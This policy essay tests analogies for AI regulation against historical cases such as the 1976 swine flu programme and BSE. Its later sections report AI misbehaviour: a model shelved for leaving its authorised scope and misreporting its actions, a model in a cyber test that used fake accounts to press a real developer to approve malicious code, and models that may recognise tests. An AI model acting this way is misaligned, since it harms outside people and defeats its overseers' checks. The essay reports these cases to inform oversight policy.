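Governments have adopted much less of the nuclear model internationally. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead set up a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments, neither of which has inspection powers. Hinton and Bengio have since joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026). People can support such a regulator without thinking AI is like a nuclear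 weapon, since aviation and shipping have international bodies too.

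## Tests for a poor analogy, tried on the past cases

People who propose an analogy for AI policy rarely say which similarity their policy depends on. Officials in the earlier cases rarely did either, so nobody checked whether it held. Six tests can help officials identify that similarity and see how they might check it before they make a decision. The tests can't prove an analogy sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling valid analogical inferences from invalid ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal scheme exists.

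### Write the inference out

Officials should start by stating the analogy in one sentence: in the source case a feature led to a result, and the new hazard shares that feature, so we expect the same result. They can then check two requirements that Bartha set out in 2010. *Prior association* requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared feature and the result. *Potential for generalization* requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

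Counting similarities is no substitute for this. The Stanford entry gives a deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. An extra similarity can even weaken a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but life was probably more likely on the ancient planet because cold makes life less likely.

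In 1976 officials drew conclusions about both immunity and deaths from the 1918 pandemic. This test would have separated the two, because the resemblance between the 1976 and 1918 viruses supported only the conclusion about immunity. Neustadt and Fineberg note in *Reflections*, a chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, that nobody knew why the 1918 influenza had been so deadly. Officials therefore had no basis for inferring a similar death toll from the resemblance.

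An analogy that passes this test deserves investigation. But a minister also needs to know how likely its conclusion is, and Bartha's requirements don't measure that.

### List what is known, unclear and presumed

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, sets out a more practical procedure, which Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) summarises for military planners. Staff sort their information about the new situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone proposes an analogy, they list its likenesses and differences. May advised them to keep discussing it if they had fewer than three of each. The number is arbitrary, but having to find a third difference makes it harder to stop at the obvious ones.

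CDC's advisers could have made such lists when they met on 10 March 1976. According to *The New Flu*, another chapter of the same book, they knew that the virus had passed between soldiers at Fort Dix and that searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad had found no further spread. It was unclear whether the virus was spreading unnoticed and how severe it would be. They presumed, as one adviser put it in summing up the meeting, that a new strain would lead to a pandemic, but they had good records of only three pandemics. *Cooper Endorses* quotes the health secretary as writing five days later that there was "evidence there will be a major flu epidemic". He might have hesitated to write that if the advice he received had identified its presumptions.

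Fineberg used the same method in 2020, when people were looking to 1976 for lessons about the coronavirus. In *Our Goal Should Be to Crush the Curve* (2020), he told ProPublica that the most obvious difference was that no swine flu epidemic occurred in 1976, whereas the coronavirus was already a pandemic. That difference is enough to answer anyone who cites 1976 as a reason to hold back during a pandemic.

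Donato's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers considered comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade and dropped them. They kept the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. The story shows that leaders can examine analogies under pressure, but it is poor evidence for the procedure, which nobody had written down yet.

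Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a related method. They asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Some experts made their forecasts unaided. Others listed analogies, noted how each resembled and differed from the conflict, rated its similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast. Averaged across the conflicts, these forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for the unaided experts and 28% for chance.

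The improvement is encouraging but uneven. Two of the eight conflicts account for about three-quarters of it, and in the nurses' dispute the unaided experts did better. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted experts who could think of no analogy as unaided, so the two groups may have differed in what they knew. A structured procedure also does not guarantee a sound result. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed".

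### Name a rival and an observation that would separate them

People tend to stop looking once they have found an analogy that supports their view. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on a comparison with Milford Haven in Britain when it approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials considered Milford Haven the most comparable site and looked no further, although it had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

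For this test, officials name another plausible source case that would lead to a different policy. They then identify an observation that is much more likely if one analogy is right than if the other is. Before making the observation, they write down how likely they think it is under each analogy.

Suppose a new respiratory virus appears. A health ministry puts the probability at 0.8 that it behaves like influenza and spreads too fast for contact tracers, and at 0.2 that it behaves like SARS and can be stopped by tracing. The influenza plan is to prepare hospitals, while the SARS plan is to hire tracers and build laboratories. In the first town with cases, staff trace and quarantine every contact they can find. The ministry estimates a probability of 0.1 that new cases there will fall within three weeks if the virus is like influenza, and 0.6 if it is like SARS.

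Cases do fall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the virus is like influenza is now:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4

The fall in cases has raised the probability that the disease is like SARS from 0.2 to 0.6, so the ministry should now prefer the SARS analogy, which it had thought only a quarter as likely as the alternative. If cases had not fallen, the probability would have dropped to 0.1.

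The calculation assumes that the virus behaves like one disease or the other. Covid-19 spread before symptoms, as influenza does, but some countries held it back for a time with contact tracing and quarantine, as they had done with SARS. It is therefore safer to compare what two analogies predict about a single property, such as spread before symptoms, than to ask which disease the new one resembles overall.

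### Fix a revision trigger and a date

Neustadt and May named one of their methods "Alexander's question", after the adviser who raised it in 1976. In Neustadt and Fineberg's version, officials ask what evidence on which subjects would make them change course, by what date they would need to see it, and what they would change to. The date matters because people can use some analogies to explain away a lack of evidence, as they could with the comparison to 1918 in the quiet summer of 1976.

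The US government reviewed the swine flu programme. After GAO recommended in 1977 that officials set key points for formal re-evaluation, CDC director Sencer replied that they had in effect held three reviews. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the reviewers in June and July had nothing to check the programme against, because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the March decision. President Ford had no reason to change his mind as long as health officials told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown.

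They suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once but started injections only if a second outbreak reached a stated size. According to *Sencer Decides*, CDC staff had already rejected stockpiling as too slow, partly because immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination. Leading sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months if the virus had reappeared. Two months is a long time in an influenza epidemic, so the staff were right to worry about delay, but that was a reason to choose a sensitive trigger, such as a small cluster of cases anywhere outside Fort Dix, rather than to have no trigger.

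The World Health Organization recommended "wait and see" for the same virus. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this advice to limits on what the member states could produce, so it may not reflect better judgement.

### Compare the cost of being wrong in each direction

A hedge is a precaution in case the analogy is wrong. Suppose it costs *c*, the analogy is wrong with probability *p*, and being wrong without the hedge would cause a loss *L*. If the hedge would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *c*. If it would prevent only half the loss, *pL* has to be more than twice *c*.

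Suppose the invented ministry has no results from the town yet, and that tracers and laboratories would cost £1.5 billion and prevent a loss of £10 billion if the virus is like SARS. Then *pL* is 0.2 × £10 billion, or £2 billion, so the hedge is worth buying even though the ministry thinks influenza is the better analogy.

The ministry might do better still to wait three weeks for the result. There is a 20% chance that cases in the town will fall, in which case the hedge would be worth £6 billion, or £4.5 billion more than it costs. If cases don't fall, the hedge would be worth only £1 billion and the ministry would not buy it. The expected gain from waiting is therefore £0.9 billion, compared with £0.5 billion from buying at once. But tracers hired three weeks late would probably prevent less of the loss. If they prevented less than two-thirds as much as tracers hired now, the ministry should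 buy at once.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) made a similar comparison for swine flu, using probabilities collected from experts. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. If the chance of an epidemic was 10% and vaccination cost a dollar a person, offering the vaccine to everyone did not produce the largest net benefit. A programme for people aged 25 and over would be worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The paper appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccination began.

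Officials could have had such figures in March, but many doctors disliked putting odds on a judgement. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health were proud that they had refused. Neustadt and Fineberg think odds are useful mainly because two people who give different numbers have to explain why.

Lipsitch, Riley, Cauchemez and colleagues write in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (2009) that officials in an epidemic have to weigh the fairly small but nearly certain harm of acting against an uncertain chance of much greater harm. This often favours early action, but only if they count all the costs. Sencer concentrated on the worst case and gave little thought to the most likely one, in which no pandemic came and CDC lost credibility. Neustadt and Fineberg warned in 1978 that this loss might endanger lives if CDC correctly foresaw the next disaster.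 Four years later, CDC warned that blood products might carry AIDS, and the memory of swine flu counted against the agency.

### Ask who chose the analogy and why it was to hand

For the last test, officials record who first made the comparison, what brought it to mind and who would have suggested something else. In 1976 Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, was one of those responsible for the comparison. The week CDC identified the virus, he published a newspaper article arguing that pandemics came every eleven years and that another was on its way. He also hoped to show the country the value of preventive medicine.

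The test can also reveal an analogy that nobody has stated. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials treated swine flu as if it were polio. Doctors understood polio well, and the polio vaccine protected people for years. But influenza viruses keep changing, the influenza vaccine worked for about a year at most, and people often mistake other illnesses for influenza. No one had to argue that the two diseases were alike, because the polio campaigns had already made mass vaccination seem natural.

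An analogy can be right even if the person who proposed it had something to gain. Knowing whether they did mainly helps in deciding whom to consult next. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking competent scientists from outside the specialists' circle to check the reasoning. At Asilomar, that would have meant inviting ecologists.

### The tests applied to past cases

The table applies the tests to eight past analogies. "Warning" means that the test would have given officials a reason to check the analogy, or hedge against it, using only what people knew at the time. In the trigger column, "Warning" means that nobody had agreed on a trigger.

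| Analogy and what people concluded from it | Inference | Lists | Rival | Trigger | Costs | Origin | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976: like 1918, so vaccinate everyone | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Mixed | Warning | No epidemic |
| January 2020: like influenza, so Britain cannot contain it | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Too pessimistic |
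| January 2020: like SARS, so little early spread | No warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | No warning | Wrong |
| January 1983: AIDS is like hepatitis B, so blood can carry it | No warning | Warning | No warning | Warning | No warning | Warning | Right |
| 1988: BSE is like scrapie, so beef is safe | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Wrong |
| 1975: engineered bacteria are like germs, so contain them | Warning | Warning | Warning | Mixed | No warning | Warning | Overstated the danger |
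| 1993: engineered food is like ordinary food, so compare the two | Warning | Warning | Warning | Unclear | Warning | Warning | Has held up on health |
| 1997: climate is like ozone, so set dated national limits | Warning | Warning | Unclear | Mixed | Unclear | Warning | Fitted badly |

The tests would have been most useful for BSE. The experiments published in 1987 had already undermined the inference from scrapie, and in 1988 the ministry could have committed to reconsidering it if the disease appeared in any animal that does not catch scrapie. The tests could not have shown that BSE would infect people, but they would have shown that scrapie's record was no evidence of BSE's safety while compensating farmers was still cheap.

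Writing out the inference would not have prevented Public Health England's mistaken analogy with SARS, because the receptor that both viruses use provided a plausible causal link. Looking for a rival analogy would have helped more. The agency's own paper mentioned that influenza can spread before symptoms, and testing people who had been exposed but still felt well could have shown whether the new virus resembled SARS or influenza in this respect. While it waited for results, the government could have hedged by quarantining travellers from affected areas whether or not they had symptoms.

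Most of the tests would have raised doubts about comparing recombinant DNA with germs, but weighing the possible harm against the inconvenience would still have favoured strict rules at first. A few years of inconvenience was acceptable while scientists found out whether the modified bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. A weak analogy can therefore justify a temporary policy.

The climate treaty's negotiators already knew the critical difference, which was that emissions came from almost every part of the economy. The tests would not have shown them what to do instead. It is hard to name another precedent that governments could have followed with more confidence, and it might have taken a decade to observe which one fit better.

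### False alarms

Two of the eight analogies were broadly sound, yet the tests would have flagged both. In January 1983 the belief that an infectious agent in blood caused AIDS was still in the "presumed" column, because nobody had found the agent. The people who demanded to see the agent were in effect relying on that test alone. Someone who applied the origin test with suspicion could also have sided with the Red Cross memo that said CDC needed an epidemic.

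Looking for a rival explanation would have favoured CDC. The idea that foreign protein in clotting concentrates was damaging the immune systems of people with haemophilia gave no reason to expect AIDS in the San Francisco infant, who had received ordinary transfusions. The consequences of being wrong also favoured CDC. It would therefore be a mistake to judge an analogy by counting the warnings against it. A presumption is a reason to look for evidence, and how long officials can keep looking depends on the harm a delay would do.

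The warnings about engineered food would have been partly useful. They might have led Monsanto to analyse sprayed soybeans sooner, which would have cost little. But if regulators had required each new crop to be tested as a food additive, they would have delayed it by years. No one has since found a health problem in the crops on sale that those tests would have caught.

Asking where an analogy came from performs worst of the tests in the table. It flags both sound analogies but not the mistaken comparison with SARS. Almost every analogy comes from someone with a relevant job, memory or interest, so knowing the source does little to show whether the analogy is right.

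### Hindsight and famous failures

Anyone who fills in such a table today knows how the cases ended. Someone who knows about the cats can easily suggest that the ministry should have watched for BSE in other species. Assessors who didn't know the outcome would judge more fairly. Green and Armstrong disguised their conflicts where they thought it necessary and threw out eight responses from experts who had recognised the real events. Historians could disguise the Fort Dix file in a similar way, though a reader who knew much about influenza would probably recognise the case.

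The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Most of these analogies are famous because something went wrong, and hardly anyone writes the history of a comparison that worked and caused no argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 90% of bad analogies and 60% of good ones, and that a fifth of the analogies officials use are bad. The test would look excellent in a collection of famous failures, but in ordinary use only 27% of the analogies it flagged would be bad. Nobody has measured the real rates. Doing so would require a sample of analogies chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

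The tests might also have made no difference. Alexander asked his question in 1976 and got no answer, and Britain's advisers warned in 2013 that no one knew how large a new outbreak was likely to be. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that experts who agree on a recommendation have little desire to reveal their disagreements about the details. They conclude that only the decision-maker can insist on hearing those disagreements.

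### The case for doing without analogies

Some critics would keep analogies out of policy arguments and rely on direct evidence and explicit models. They argue that people choose a comparison for the impression it makes, and that the audience then accepts many details nobody has defended. An analogy may show that something could happen without showing that it probably will.

The past cases partly support these critics. According to History News Network, one authority calls 1918 a "cataclysmic" crisis while another stresses its "surprisingly mild" economic effects, so people can cite the same pandemic for opposite policies. Direct measurement also makes some comparisons unnecessary. Once researchers know how many people a patient infects, and what share of those infections happen before symptoms, officials can calculate whether isolating the sick will be enough without comparing the disease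 to influenza or SARS.

Defenders of analogy reply that direct models also depend on borrowed assumptions. When a decision about a new epidemic is due, modelers may have to use a serial interval or death rate from an older disease. Schoenbaum and colleagues used an explicit calculation, but the experts who supplied their estimates had only a few past pandemics to go on. The ozone models of the early 1980s were based on chemistry rather than on an earlier disaster, yet they failed to predict the Antarctic hole because they included only reactions between gases, not those on polar stratospheric clouds. Extending a recent trend also assumes that the future will resemble the past.

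The critics are still right that a model, when available, is better than an analogy. Researchers can change one assumption in a model and keep the rest, for example by replacing a borrowed number with a measured one, while people tend to accept or reject an analogy whole. Until a model is available, analogies may be most useful for questioning what officials already believe, which History News Network calls the best use of history. In January 2020 Whitehall's planners believed that a pandemic virus could not be contained, and SARS was a reason to doubt this. Influenza was likewise a reason to doubt Public Health England's assumption that people spread the new virus mainly after they fell ill.

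## The tests applied to AI

Nobody knows yet how the analogies for AI will turn out, so hindsight can't distort these tests as it can with the historical cases. Governments also still have time to act on the results. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on five of the analogies, each of which supports some policies and not others.

### Nuclear materials: is there an input to watch?

Treating chips like uranium makes sense only if developers need them and inspectors can find and count them. Both conditions still hold for the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and purchases that large are hard to hide.

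The likeness is much weaker for abilities that AI already has. For decades the IAEA has used 25 kg of uranium-235 as the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, but the price of a given AI ability keeps falling. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, which is far faster than the average. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of only about 3-fold on a mathematics test.

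These figures are for running a model, not training it, so they don't show how many chips a newcomer would need. But a newcomer doesn't have to train a model if a developer has published one's weights, the numbers that make it work. According to 2025 data from Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives developers another way to make up for scarce chips. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals" (November 2026) that one American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among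 several. Uranium differs because a state cannot obtain fissile material by studying what another state's reactor produces.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a general-purpose capability to the public. But Gibbons finds the comparison useful for thinking about decisions made by one person. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and a few chief executives decide alone whether to release models that other people could misuse. Some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. A government could apply the same rule to AI releases, even if AI chips have nothing in common with uranium.

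In defending chip controls, Sastry and colleagues claim only that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, and most of this evidence does not contradict that claim either. It does show limits to what the controls can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to develop today, that this number falls by a factor of three each year, and that inspectors can find any site with more than 10,000 chips. In a little over two years, new developers could build the ability at sites too small for inspectors to be sure of finding. Governments can therefore use chip controls to see who is training the largest models and to gain time, but not to keep an existing ability scarce.

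Encryption software is a rival analogy for AI. The United States controlled exports of strong encryption as a munition for much of the 1990s. It relaxed most of the controls in 2000, when the software was already available abroad. An official who started from this analogy would put less effort into keeping AI from others and more into defending against its misuse.

### Medicines: do tests predict behaviour after release?

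OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best recent evidence for the comparison with medicines. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which concerned staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. OpenAI found the problem before customers did, but because it never released the model, nobody can compare the test results with the model's behaviour in use. Drug companies also cannot approve their own drugs, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objects that a private company should not be making the decision about Astra.

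A model that passes is harder to interpret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three reviewers work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Developers make nearly every new model more capable, which is like raising the dose of a drug that seemed safe mainly because the dose was small, and a regulator would want new trials before anyone did that.

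In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate to show this. To fill the gap in the pre-release evidence, METR relied partly on what had happened since the release, including the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

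Medicine has the same problem with rare harms. Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 swine flu vaccine was too rare for trials to find. An AI model that does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without doing it. Drug regulators therefore keep watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale, and AI regulators could similarly monitor models after release.

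A more serious difference is that a drug stays the same substance for years, while AI models change quickly. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, and had planned GPT-6.1 for October. A year-long review would often end after the company had replaced the model.

The second difference is that an AI model may recognise a test, which a drug cannot do. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on a test of hacking skills in which it had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious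 code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they could tell they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

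Hinton compared AI to drugs mainly to argue that companies should have to prove safety first. If no available test can prove safety, that requirement will either block every powerful model or become a formality. The comparison still supports having someone other than the developer judge the evidence.

A rival analogy compares AI to a new employee who will handle sensitive systems. Employees also know when someone is watching them, so employers don't rely on the interview alone. They restrict a new employee's access, check the work and extend access gradually. For AI, that would mean a staged release with close monitoring instead of a single approval.

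### FINRA: are there standards, and can examiners be independent?

A brokerage inspector can check whether the firm kept clients' money separate from its own, because the rules define what that means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no such rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but they may simply have trained their models to do well on them. Cotra, who works with METR, also finds the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove.

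The comparison works better for narrower duties. An examiner can already check whether a company reported an incident on time or limited access to its model weights. A body like FINRA could begin with those checks and postpone judgements about loss of control until researchers have better methods.

An outside evaluator that depends on an AI company for access can still publicly question the company's judgement. In November 2026, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

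However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other developers move faster. It also had the right to veto the October review of misalignment, but removed nothing from that review.

Financial examiners keep companies' secrets too, but outsiders know roughly what a clean inspection means. Without an agreed standard, outsiders would need to see the evidence to know how much to trust a favourable verdict. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as they can, which would also make it easier to spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

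Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot revoke those supervisors' legal powers. The auditors that companies agreed in December to hire could face the same problem. It would be less serious for a body under the SEC, though FINRA has faced accusations of favouritism despite SEC supervision.

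The NIH committee on recombinant DNA is a useful rival precedent because it had no settled standards to work from, and NIH ran experiments on the hazard. A government following that example would fund research on how to test AI before it asked anyone to certify models.

### Pathogens: can people grade the hazard in stable levels?

Biosafety levels are useful because a laboratory can usually look up a microbe's level before handling it, and the level seldom changes. Similar levels for AI would be useful only if developers could measure a model's danger before release and the result stayed valid for a while.

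"Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is the most direct attempt at such a measurement in biology. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out.

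Developers' own grades depend more on tests of the models and on judgement. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers known weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong biology and hacking safeguards, so the danger to the public depends on both the model and those safeguards.

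Anthropic also revised its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research between its February and August risk reports. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. It adds that Anthropic's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

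*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, that the latest version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. He has a point, since a fixed list of precautions goes out of date. But a threshold does little to restrain a developer that can change both the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it.

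Frequent rule changes don't rule out the pathogen analogy. NIH also changed its containment rules often, but it did so in public and with experimental evidence. AI companies could meet the same standard if they published the reason for each change and let someone outside the company approve it.

Comparing an AI model to a dangerous microbe is also useful when planning tests. Anyone who had thought of Mythos 5 that way would have tested it on a sealed network. AISI deliberately left internet access on during its test, which was its standard practice at the time, and it has since stopped doing so.

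Seasonal influenza is a better analogy for grading the safety of AI systems. The World Health Organization reviews its recommended vaccine strains twice a year because the virus keeps changing. A ministry that followed this precedent would give every safety grade an expiry date.

### Normal technology: is adoption slow enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI gradually, so rapid progress in model capabilities does not refute their view. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If this trend continued, it would grow about 100-fold in the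 two years a legislature might take to pass a law.

The economy shows much less change. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent" (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

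Studies of programmers help explain the difference. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, though managers were presumably watching that number, and the share later reversed did not rise. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not keep up either. The increase in releases is roughly what one would expect if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster.

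Judgement may be part of the remaining work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the result.

AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model before they sell it. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

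METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It found that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because of Anthropic's redactions, but they are very different from the pattern in ordinary software firms.

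Comparing AI to normal technology is therefore a reasonable basis for leaving hospitals, banks and employers to their existing regulators, but a poor reason to wait for economic statistics before acting on research inside AI companies.

The obvious alternative analogy for a rapid acceleration in AI research is an epidemic. National productivity figures would respond late to the acceleration, much as deaths rise only some time after infections do. Britain's experience in March 2020 shows how much harm a short delay can do when the underlying quantity is doubling.

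### Triggers that governments could measure

Each trigger in the table applies to one use of an analogy, and officials would check it every six months. The exact numbers are debatable.

| Analogy and policy | What to measure | Result that would trigger a change | New course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: limit chips to keep an ability scarce | Time until an open model on uncontrolled hardware matches the most advanced models on a hacking or biology test | Under six months, twice in a row | Spend more on defences |
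| Medicines: approve models before release | Rate of unauthorised actions in tests and in the first 90 days of use | Over three times higher in use, for two of the last five models | Release in stages, with limited access |
| FINRA: let outside examiners pass or fail models | Verdicts of two teams that examine the same model separately | Disagreement on more than one model in five | Pay for research on testing and publish the evidence |
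| Pathogens: set precautions by safety level | Scores on the tests that kept a model below a level | Over 90% of the maximum | Apply the next level until a harder test exists |
| Normal technology: rely on existing regulators | Independent estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research | Above 3 times, twice in a row | Regulate research inside AI companies directly |

The chip trigger may be reached soon, since the gap for consumer hardware was already a year or less in 2025. A government that adopted it should have its plan for defences ready. The research trigger requires two results because one estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 could easily mislead.

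AI companies hold much of the data needed for these triggers. The CDC had the same difficulty with AIDS when some blood banks would not name their donors. Before relying on a trigger, legislators would need to require AI companies to disclose the relevant measurements, at least in confidence.

### A procedure for a ministry or legislature

The forthcoming American standards for AI companies' internal controls are a convenient example. Officials could follow four steps.

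1. **Record the analogy.** Write down the inference and mark its key likeness as known, unclear or presumed. If the source case is finance, the note might say: "Outside audits reveal misconduct in finance because the rules define it. AI companies will also have outside audits, so we expect the same." The note would have to list clear rules for AI as presumed.
2. **Assign someone to argue a rival.** Choose a person from another field and give them the same evidence. Officials can easily ignore an appointed critic, so the minister or committee chair should have to reply in writing.
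3. **Set triggers and review dates.** Name the person who will collect each measurement and the person who must act on it.
4. **Write expiry into the rules.** Let numbers such as test scores and computing thresholds lapse after a year unless someone renews them with current evidence.

An expiry date that covers a whole law can do harm. If the law lapses during a legislative deadlock, companies that dislike it gain by prolonging the deadlock. It is safer to keep the basic duties, such as reporting incidents and admitting examiners, and let only the technical details expire. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. The European Commission can change the computing threshold for general-purpose models without a new law, but the old threshold stays in force until it does.

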